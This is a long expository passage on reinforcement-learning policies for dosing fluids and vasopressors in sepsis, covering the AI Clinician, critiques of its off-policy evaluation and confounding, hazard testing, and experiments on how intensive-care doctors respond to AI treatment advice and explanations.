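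To find the best policy, the program starts with a random one, calculates the values, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

### From hospital records to a table of doses

Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston for training. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including age, vital signs and blood tests. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state in the model. Two more states represented discharge and death.

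For each treatment, the researchers divided the doses that doctors had given into four ranges and added "none" as a fifth option. Five options for fluid and five for vasopressor make 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The researchers estimated the probability of moving from one state to another after each action by counting how often patients did so, and they left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.

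The result was a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The software finds the state closest to the patient's measurements and looks up the action with the highest value in that row. The original AI Clinician was therefore not a neural network, although later papers sometimes describe it as one.

A person can follow the lookup easily, but the number in the table is harder to understand. It depends on the values of all the states the patient might pass through later, and each state is defined by averages of 48 measurements and has no medical name. The training stays lasted about 14 blocks on average, which left an average of only about ten recorded decisions for each of the table's 18,750 cells, and far fewer for unusual doses.

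The states depend partly on chance, because the clustering starts from random points. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues built a simpler sepsis policy with 100 states and repeated the process with different starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different clusterings and selected the one with the best estimated performance. A doctor may therefore ask why the AI Clinician recommends a dose that another run of the same program would not have recommended.

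### Two doses, worked through

In an invented example, a patient can get a low or a high dose of vasopressor. Four hours later she will be either stable or in shock. Patients who are stable at that point have a 90% chance of survival, and those in shock have a 40% chance. With rewards of +100 and −100, and ignoring the discount, the two later states have these values:

- Stable: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80
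- In shock: 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20

In the records, 70% of similar patients were stable after the low dose and 50% after the high dose. The values of the doses are then:

- Low dose: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−20) = 50
- High dose: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−20) = 30

The program recommends the low dose, for which it forecasts a 75% chance of survival instead of 65%. But suppose the state contains two kinds of patient whom doctors can tell apart at the bedside, for example by mottled skin that nobody records. Doctors mostly gave the high dose to the sicker patients:

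| Patients | Stable after low dose | Stable after high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| More ill | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The high dose works better for both groups. It looks worse overall only because most of the people who received it were sicker. If the later survival chances are the same for both groups, the true value of the high dose is 10 points higher for every patient, but the program estimates it to be 20 points lower. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a factor left out of the analysis affects both the treatment and the outcome. More records of the same kind would not correct the error.

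"The low dose has the higher value" is a correct behaviour explanation because it accurately reports the model's forecast, which is calculated from its states, its counts and the assumption that doctors will follow the policy later. It is not a clinical justification, which would need a medical account of why less vasopressor suits this patient, or evidence from a fair comparison of the doses. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was misleading for much the same reason, but the doctors could recognise that pattern. Here the relevant fact is missing from the records, so no explanation computed from the model's inputs could reveal it.

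### Replacing the table with a neural network

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network calculates the values directly from the patient's measurements. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020) describes an early deep version for sepsis by Raghu and colleagues, who also used five fluid and five vasopressor ranges. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version with the same 25 dose combinations. One network, the "actor", chooses a combination, and another, the "critic", estimates its value. Training also uses a second copy of each network.

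A network can respond to small differences between patients, an advantage over a table, which gives the same advice for everyone in a state. But a researcher who doubts an entry in the table can look up how often doctors gave that dose in that state and what happened next. A network has no such entry, because every training case affects the same shared parameters. It can also produce a value for a patient unlike any in the records, or for a dose that doctors never gave to such patients, without any sign that the value is a guess. In Lin's system, another network first turns the 48 measurements into 200 new numbers, so even the inputs to the policy are not things a doctor measures.

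The reward can still be open to inspection. Lin and colleagues gave 15 points for survival and took away 15 for death, with smaller rewards and penalties during treatment. A one-point rise in SOFA, a score for organ failure, subtracts 0.125 points, while a one-unit rise in lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, subtracts about 1.5. An intensive-care doctor could reasonably ask why lactate counts for so much more. This is a medical question about the goal of treatment, which the developers can answer without explaining the network.

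### Estimating results for patients treated differently

Komorowski and colleagues had no patients whose doctors had followed the AI Clinician, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from patients treated in other ways. Their method, importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the policy would have chosen. The basic weight for one patient is

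w = Π [ π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where the product runs over all the time steps t. The top of the fraction is the probability that the AI policy would choose the dose the patient actually received, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

If a policy always chooses a single dose, one disagreement reduces the patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the researchers assumed for the evaluation that the policy chose its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. If the 1% is spread evenly, a disagreement still reduces the weight by a factor of about 2,400 compared with an agreement on an equally common dose.

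The researchers then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions in a separate database held by Philips, counting deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days. They estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI policy would have given less fluid on average and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. The researchers wrote that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment is "on average reliably higher than human clinicians" and that the system would need testing in clinical trials.

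Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for turning such values into death rates. With the AI Clinician's discount factor and stays of about 14 steps, 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, while 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. That would mean preventing about nine in ten deaths, which Komorowski and colleagues never claimed and which better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to achieve, so the estimate was probably far too optimistic.

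### How few patients counted

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) lists three questions for readers to ask about such studies. Did the program have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients did the evaluation really use? Will the policy behave as intended with new patients? Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote both this article and the 2018 paper on evaluation, so they knew about these problems.

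The 2018 paper shows how serious the second problem can be. Gottesman's team trained its own sepsis policy with 750 states and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received the treatment that the policy recommended at every step. Those 25 were not typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

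The same paper reports that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no similar patients who went without treatment, so minimal treatment looked better than treatments with a known high death rate. Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to consider only actions that doctors often take, and to use such policies to refine current practice.

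Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, that they had limited the choice of actions in this way. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, which leaves 237 states, nearly a third, where at most 5% had received it.

The reply also reports a check on the model, in which the team simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. In the simulation 22.47% died, almost exactly the real figure of 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce what happened under ordinary care, but it doesn't test the forecast that matters, which is what would happen if doctors started using different doses.

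### Lower death rates when doctors agreed

The 2018 paper's second, more intuitive piece of evidence was that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses came closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations. A plot of deaths against the difference between the given and recommended doses is U-shaped, with its lowest point at zero difference. Readers can easily mistake this for proof that the recommended dose is best.

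Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy and for two obviously bad ones, which gave random doses or no treatment. All three curves were similar because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. Most of the dose ranges are small compared with the largest doses in the records, so a policy's recommendation usually sits near zero on the graph. A large difference between the recommended and actual doses therefore occurs mainly when a patient received a lot of the drug because she was very ill.

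In the reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe another weakness of their graph. It averages each patient's difference over the whole stay, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

Researchers kept using the method. Lin and colleagues report a death rate of 11.6% when doctors gave exactly the doses their network recommended, compared with a baseline of 15.7%. They acknowledge Gottesman's warning and compare both drugs at once in response. But this comparison still groups patients by how much their doctors departed from the recommendation, so it does not remove the effect of illness on the dose.

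### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), a team mostly from Emory University, published a much harsher critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 500 models a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors, which they write "does not pass the smell test".

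Komorowski and colleagues reply that importance sampling evaluates a no-treatment policy only on patients who needed no treatment, who were healthier to begin with. They add that this effect alone cannot explain the AI policy's high score, because the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a fair defence of the policy but not of the evaluation method. If the method can rank no treatment above real doctors, a high score is weak evidence for any policy.

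Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician, using one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one example, a patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for much of a 15-hour period, and their model suggested no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one selected patient proves little. The patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The example does not show that the AI Clinician would have made the same recommendation.

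The criticism of the four-hour blocks is harder to dismiss. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one block, the summary may show normal pressure together with a vasopressor. The program could then learn that the drug suits patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

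Komorowski and colleagues defend the survival reward more strongly. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to get some reward for keeping blood pressure at a safe level. Komorowski's group replies that treatments that improve such short-term measurements have sometimes made survival worse, and that patients care about surviving. A better explanation of the model's behaviour would not settle this disagreement, because it is about medicine.

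### Feature importance for a policy

The 2018 paper calls the AI Clinician's decisions "clinically interpretable". To support this, the researchers trained two random forests, one to predict when doctors had given each drug and the other to predict when the AI Clinician would recommend it. They then ranked the inputs by importance and reported that the AI Clinician relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements.

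Jeter and colleagues object that such a ranking covers all patients and doesn't explain any individual dose. They imagine a policy that copies doctors except when a patient has many other diseases, in which case it withdraws treatment. The ranking would identify those diseases as important but give no medical reason for any treatment. Komorowski and colleagues concede that their method "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient". They think the example supports their case, since the ranking would reveal what drove the policy's decisions.

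An auditor who saw that the number of other diseases was at the top of the list could investigate and discover the withdrawals, much as developers can use explanations to find faults across many patients. But the list doesn't show whether high or low values of a variable lead to treatment. A policy that gave vasopressors to patients with high blood pressure and withheld them from those with low pressure would also have blood pressure at the top. The random forests also predicted only whether the AI Clinician would recommend a drug, not the dose, which is most of what a doctor needs to decide.

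### Testing for unsafe doses

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including three of the AI Clinician's original developers, used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazards. They then counted how often doctors chose the dangerous dose and how often the policy recommended it, using records with 984,269 decision points. They did not examine how the policy reached its recommendations.

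| Hazard | Decision points with a patient at risk | Share where clinicians gave the hazardous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid despite adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

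Overall, clinicians made one of these choices at 21,489 points, or 2.2% of the total, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The AI Clinician did better than the clinicians on three hazards, but the difference on the hazard listed third in the table was not statistically significant.

The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The number of hazardous choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to avoid leaving low blood pressure untreated. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the change improved safety without much loss of performance. The counts support the safety claim, but the performance claim again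 depends on off-policy evaluation, which gave the original policy almost the full 100 points that certain survival would earn under the original reward scheme.

The comparison with clinicians also needs care. When Festor and colleagues used SHAP to study the doctors' "unsafe" decisions, they found that patients left with low blood pressure tended to be less ill in other ways. Some doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. Others may have stopped trying to raise it because the patient was dying, although the researchers had tried to exclude such cases. There is no agreed threshold between safe and unsafe blood pressure, and the study did not measure whether patients did worse after the "unsafe" decisions.

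Even so, unlike feature importance, this kind of test gives a doctor a medical reason for each hazard, such as that untreated low blood pressure can lead to organ failure. People wrote these reasons down before anyone retrained the policy, much as Swartout's program began with written principles about digitalis. Such a reason can justify avoiding a particular dose, but it cannot show which of the remaining doses is best.

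A penalty also discourages a treatment without ruling it out. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against expressing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a program can violate an exclusion if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The retrained policy still recommended hazardous treatment nearly 19,000 times. A separate rule could block every such recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor, who may know of a good reason for an exception. Later researchers have used formal verification, which can check a policy more systematically than counting its choices in past records.

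### The evidence ladder

Zhao's survey, published in September 2026, ranks evidence about treatment policies on a ladder of six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it. The right-hand column applies the ladder to the AI Clinician:

| Rung | Central question | The AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical problem faithfully? | Critics dispute the four-hour blocks and the survival-only reward |
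| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their doses |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | A high estimated value, from an unreliable method |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | A test on a second database and the study of four hazards |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real work? | In 2022 its developers still wanted more tests on past records before field testing |
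| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Requires a product in use |

Experiments such as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* have since shown doctors the system's advice, but in scenarios based on past patients.

Zhao reviewed the literature through 2025 and found the wider field similarly "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Acute-care researchers commonly train policies on one or two intensive-care databases and compare estimated rewards. Researchers developing apps that encourage exercise or remind people to take medicine run randomised experiments more often, since a badly chosen message does little harm. However, they tend to measure short-term behaviour instead of health. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, still calls for prospective evaluation of policies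 like the AI Clinician before hospitals use them.

A prospective study could begin silently, with the software making recommendations that no doctor sees. This would show whether it works with live data and how often it suggests something alarming, but not whether its advice helps patients. Testing whether it helps requires showing doctors the advice, and they will follow some of it and reject the rest. Zhao points out that patients' treatment then comes from a joint policy of the doctor and the software.

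Off-policy evaluation of the software alone provides little information about what happens when doctors follow only some of its recommendations. For example, the AI Clinician might recommend less fluid now because its forecast includes a vasopressor in four hours. If the doctor accepts the first recommendation and rejects the second, the patient gets too little of both. The estimated value of the smaller fluid dose no longer applies, and a doctor who saw only an explanation of that dose could not have known that it depended on the vasopressor.

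## Experiments with intensive-care doctors given sepsis treatment advice

Researchers in Britain and the United States have used written cases and a simulated ward to study how doctors respond to a treatment policy's advice.

### Advice with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 study by Myura Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London, tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. Two of the system's developers, Komorowski and Faisal, were on the team. Each doctor assessed 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The other 12 came from a set of 24 real patient records, and each doctor saw them under four conditions:

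- the patient's data alone;
- the data and a chart of the doses that doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses;
- the data, the recommended doses and a feature-importance explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the average dose compared with what doctors chose from the patient's data alone.

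| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts with AI advice were statistically significant, while those with other doctors' doses were not. The researchers counted movement in either direction, so even two groups with identical information would have differed somewhat by chance. Adding the explanation did not substantially change the effect of the advice.

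This particular explanation was unlikely to help much. The AI Clinician sorts patients into groups called states, and the screen listed the five measurements that were closest to the average for the patient's state. This is a behaviour explanation of how the software grouped the patient, and it gives no reason why patients in that group should get a particular dose. If the list included sodium, for example, a doctor would learn that the patient's sodium was typical of the group, but not whether more vasopressor would help. Several participants said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

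Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average rating of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice, so a developer who asks doctors whether they like an explanation may learn little about its effect on their prescriptions. The same caution applies to older surveys such as Teach and Shortliffe's, in which physicians ranked explanation first.

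The advice also made doses vary more between doctors when the recommended dose was higher than doctors usually chose, and less when it was lower. The AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor than doctors give, so it might make vasopressor treatment less consistent.

There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the study measured only how much the advice influenced the doses doctors chose. It could not show whether a shift of 90 ml an hour was an improvement or a mistake.

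### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

The Imperial group next tested whether doctors would catch bad advice. They simulated a ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses produced usable data.

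Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed both drugs, then saw a recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves, which would have made the heart pump against more resistance. The doctors believed the advice came from a system that had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested in practice.

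The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the software if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including requests for a second opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. In the remaining cases, about six of 76, the doctor did neither, even though the researchers had deliberately made the errors extreme.

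Colleagues provided part of the protection. Doctors requested a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice, and junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones. A junior doctor working at night might have no one to ask. Colleagues can also make things worse. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse, following a script, tried three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the software. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation.

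### Where the doctors looked

The screen showed four explanations alongside each recommendation:

- a sentence about how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, according to the software's estimated values;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed;
- the five most important inputs;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the software's training.

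The glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The doctors did not look significantly more at the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they may have recognised an extreme recommendation without needing to investigate it.

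Doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings again did not correlate with their behaviour, measured here by how much they looked at each type of explanation.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not clearly protect doctors from unsafe advice. This is a reasonable summary of where the doctors looked, but the experiment could not have shown much protection. For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so reading them carefully would not have revealed which one the doctor had received. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. In a real product, an explanation computed for a dangerous dose might look odd, and a doctor might notice this at a glance. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without explanations.

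### An advice system that struggled with complex patients

Extreme overdoses are relatively easy to reject. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines the harder case in which both the doctor and the software are often wrong.

Their software is simpler than a reinforcement-learning policy. A neural network finds 100 moments in past patients' records when the patient's condition resembled the current patient's. The software sorts these moments by treatment, using four options for fluid balance and three for vasopressors, and calculates the share of patients who died in hospital after each of the 12 combinations. It recommends the combination with the lowest death rate.

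This method is open to the same confounding as the AI Clinician. On a sample screen, the software recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, and labels this plan as low-risk compared with other treatments. Doctors often withdraw these drugs because a patient is recovering, so the low death rate may result from the recovery, even though the network is designed to match patients who are similarly ill.

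The researchers first tested the software on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated its value by importance sampling, giving 15 points for survival, minus 15 for death and small adjustments for changes in organ failure. Overall, the software scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors who had treated the patients. But it scored 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal results in many areas, such as heart, liver and kidney function, and 1.43 points lower among patients whose plausible treatments differed widely.

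Either of those two deficits could be due to chance, but in both groups the software did significantly worse, relative to doctors, than it did with other patients. There was no such drop for patients with severe organ failure, which suggests that conflicting information affects the software's performance more than severe illness does. Importance sampling has known weaknesses, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, the pattern is a problem for the product, because clinicians had told the researchers in earlier work that they wanted help with complex cases.

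### Three types of advice

For the second part, the researchers wrote up six complex cases from real records. One patient was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia and an irregular heartbeat. She was breathing 100% oxygen, and her blood pressure was falling. Fluid might have raised her blood pressure but could have collected in her lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

The experiment included 228 US critical-care physicians, most of them at academic hospitals. Each treated between four and six of the patients, choosing from 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours, and had no AI advice for one randomly selected patient. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one type of advice:

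- Recommended Treatment showed the single plan with the lowest estimated death rate.
- Options to Consider showed two or three plans with low estimated death rates.
- Options to Avoid showed between one and three plans with the highest estimated death rates.

To decide which choices were good, five critical-care specialists with 15 to 22 years of experience rated every plan for every patient. They did not see the software's output, and they scored each plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). If their ratings differed by more than three points, they discussed the plan and agreed on a score. Otherwise the researchers took the median. A plan was "optimal" if it had the highest score for that patient, and each patient had one to four optimal plans. The highest score was sometimes only 5, so "optimal" did not always mean that the panel was confident.

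| Type of advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. The advice does not explain the whole gap, because physicians without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time. None of the three types of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. The significant difference was between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid.

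That difference is less certain than it looks. The researchers had preregistered a comparison of the full seven-point scores, but later made the share of optimal choices their main measure because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, Recommended Treatment still did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Improving on a bad recommendation

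To find out how physicians had overcome such weak recommendations, the researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and checked whether each physician chose the recommended plan, a neighbouring one or one further away.

Some physicians simply followed the advice. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% among those without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, other physicians tended to choose a neighbouring plan, and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommended one.

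Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". In one case, a 63-year-old woman arrived in intensive care with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a neighbouring plan, which was to start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The software could not have recommended this plan because none of its 12 options was conditional.

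The researchers think that physicians reconsidered the patient when they disagreed with a recommendation. That is plausible, and a few participants described something similar, including one who felt as though "someone else was watching over me". But the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers very few patients. If following every recommendation gives 31.8% optimal choices, the recommendation was right for about two of the six patients, so the evidence about poor advice comes from only four. For those four, good plans were often close to the recommended one. If the recommendation had been far from any good plan, physicians who moved part of the way towards it might have made worse decisions.

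### Whether less direct advice improves reasoning

Many designers believe that software should support clinicians' reasoning instead of giving them an answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same research group, takes this view and suggests that indirect tools may be more promising where good recommendations are hard to produce. A physician who sees several options, or only a warning about bad ones, still has to choose. The October experiment tested whether having to choose would protect physicians from imperfect advice.

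Physicians with Options to Consider performed about the same as those without advice. They chose the listed plans more often, but again the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Physicians with Options to Avoid moved away from good plans when the software wrongly warned against them. Some physicians with Options to Consider found it confusing to see very different treatments side by side, and 23 of those with Options to Avoid wanted to know what to do instead. The researchers suggest that the single recommendation was simple enough to leave physicians more attention for the patient.

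The results also do not support the FDA's preference for lists over single answers, although the difference between Recommended Treatment and Options to Consider was not statistically significant.

However, the experiment varied only the number of options and whether the software recommended them or warned against them. None of the three types gave a medical argument for a treatment, so the result does not show that clinical justification is useless. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, 23 asked for a causal explanation of the advice, 13 asked for references to the medical literature, and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the software used. Earlier surveys suggest that doctors may not use what they ask for, but nobody has yet tested this kind of explanation with this software.

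### What this means for independent review

Most doctors in the simulated ward rejected the unsafe advice, but there was no clear sign that the explanations had led them to do so. They seem to have relied on their own assessment of the patient. This differs from the usual argument for explanations as a safeguard, which, as Nagendran and colleagues describe it, is that doctors will reject unsafe advice because they find its explanation unconvincing.

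This matters for the fourth criterion of the US exemption, which a developer can meet by providing information that nobody uses. Doctors need time to review advice, but excluding time-critical decisions does not ensure that they will review it. The doctors in the simulated ward had no time pressure and still did not study the explanations noticeably more when the advice was dangerous.

The studies also suggest that doctors' judgment guards against some errors better than others. Doctors usually caught extreme doses. In the American experiment, where the errors were subtler, they adopted poor recommendations about as readily as good ones, though many other doctors improved on them. A regulator who relies on independent review should therefore ask for tests with plausible mistakes as well as obvious ones.

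Asking doctors to commit to a plan before they see the advice might help more than another explanation. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) reports that this can reduce over-reliance, while richer explanations can increase it even when they are incorrect. The doctors in the simulated ward prescribed before they saw the advice, which may partly explain why they rejected so much of the unsafe advice. The ward study cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

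The exemption's condition that clinicians not rely "primarily" on a recommendation is also hard to apply when they follow only part of it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found that intensive-care clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. In the 2026 experiment, physicians tended to accept the advice about fluid and adjust the vasopressor. A physician who does this has used her own judgment, but the software has still influenced the treatment, and she may not know whether it was for the better.

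### What simulated cases cannot show

No real patient received any of these treatments, so none of the studies can show whether the advice saves lives. The expert panel is a sensible substitute for patient outcomes, but if a policy found a better treatment that specialists did not yet recognise, the panel would mark it down, and physicians who rejected it would score higher. This is a problem because developers of treatment policies hope to improve on current practice. The simulated ward has the same problem, because the researchers defined unsafe doses as those most intensive-care doctors would consider inappropriate.

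The experiments also gave doctors little time to develop habits. In the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were dangerous and each doctor saw only six. A doctor who had received hundreds of good recommendations over several months might check the next one less carefully, but a doctor who knew the product well might have learned where it tends to fail. Participants knew researchers were studying their decisions, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift.

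The experiments asked doctors for one decision per patient. On a real ward, a doctor can give some fluid, examine the patient again and change the treatment, and intensive-care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose to meet it. The experiments therefore could not show whether a doctor would correct a bad choice an hour later, or whether a series of small shifts towards the software's advice would add up to a harmful dose.

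The type of simulation can affect the results. *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the eye-tracking paper, reports that variation among doctors' prescriptions differed between the simulated ward and the researchers' earlier computer-based experiment. Results may change again in a real hospital. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made patients' outcomes worse when a hospital used it.

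## A deep sepsis treatment policy examined with verification and explanation tools

Developers can learn a good deal about a treatment policy before any doctor sees its advice. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a neural-network sepsis policy with a tool that combines model checking with measurements of how much each input matters to the policy. Model checking calculates the exact probability that a system will reach a particular condition, such as a patient's death.

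### A benchmark made from patient records

Gross's policy treats simulated patients in ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark for comparing reinforcement-learning programs. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from about 17,000 patient records, largely following the design of the AI Clinician. The benchmark has 716 states, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and four-hour steps. A policy earns 1 point if the patient survives and 0 if not, so its average score is the probability of survival.

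Choudhary and colleagues counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. They had too little data on rare treatments, so in each state they kept only those that doctors had given about 20 times or more. If a policy chooses any other treatment, the benchmark applies the average effect of the common ones. This avoids inventing results for unfamiliar treatments, but it makes a dangerous and unusual dose look no worse than ordinary care.

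The AI Clinician used a lower cut-off of five. When Choudhary and colleagues tried the same cut-off, the best possible survival rate in the benchmark rose from 88% to 96%, compared with 77% among the real patients. They suspect that the best policy chose rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. The same weakness may have contributed to the AI Clinician's implausibly good results.

### From a decision model to a Markov chain

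The benchmark is a Markov decision process. In each state someone chooses a treatment, and chance then determines the next state. Such a model has no single survival probability, because survival depends on the treatments chosen. Once a developer fixes the policy, each state has one treatment and only chance determines what happens next. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to the next.

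Gross gives a small example that can be worked by hand. A patient in the starting state can get treatment A or B:

- After A, 30% of patients survive and 70% move to a second state.
- After B, 40% move to the second state and 60% die.
- From the second state, 80% survive and 20% die.

A policy that chooses A has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. One that chooses B has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are the best and worst results any policy can achieve in this model.

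For a larger chain, the survival probability x(s) from each state s satisfies

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × x(s′)

where π(s) is the treatment that the policy chooses, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and x is 1 for survival and 0 for death. There is one equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together. To find the best possible result, it uses whichever treatment gives the highest x(s) in each state instead of π(s).

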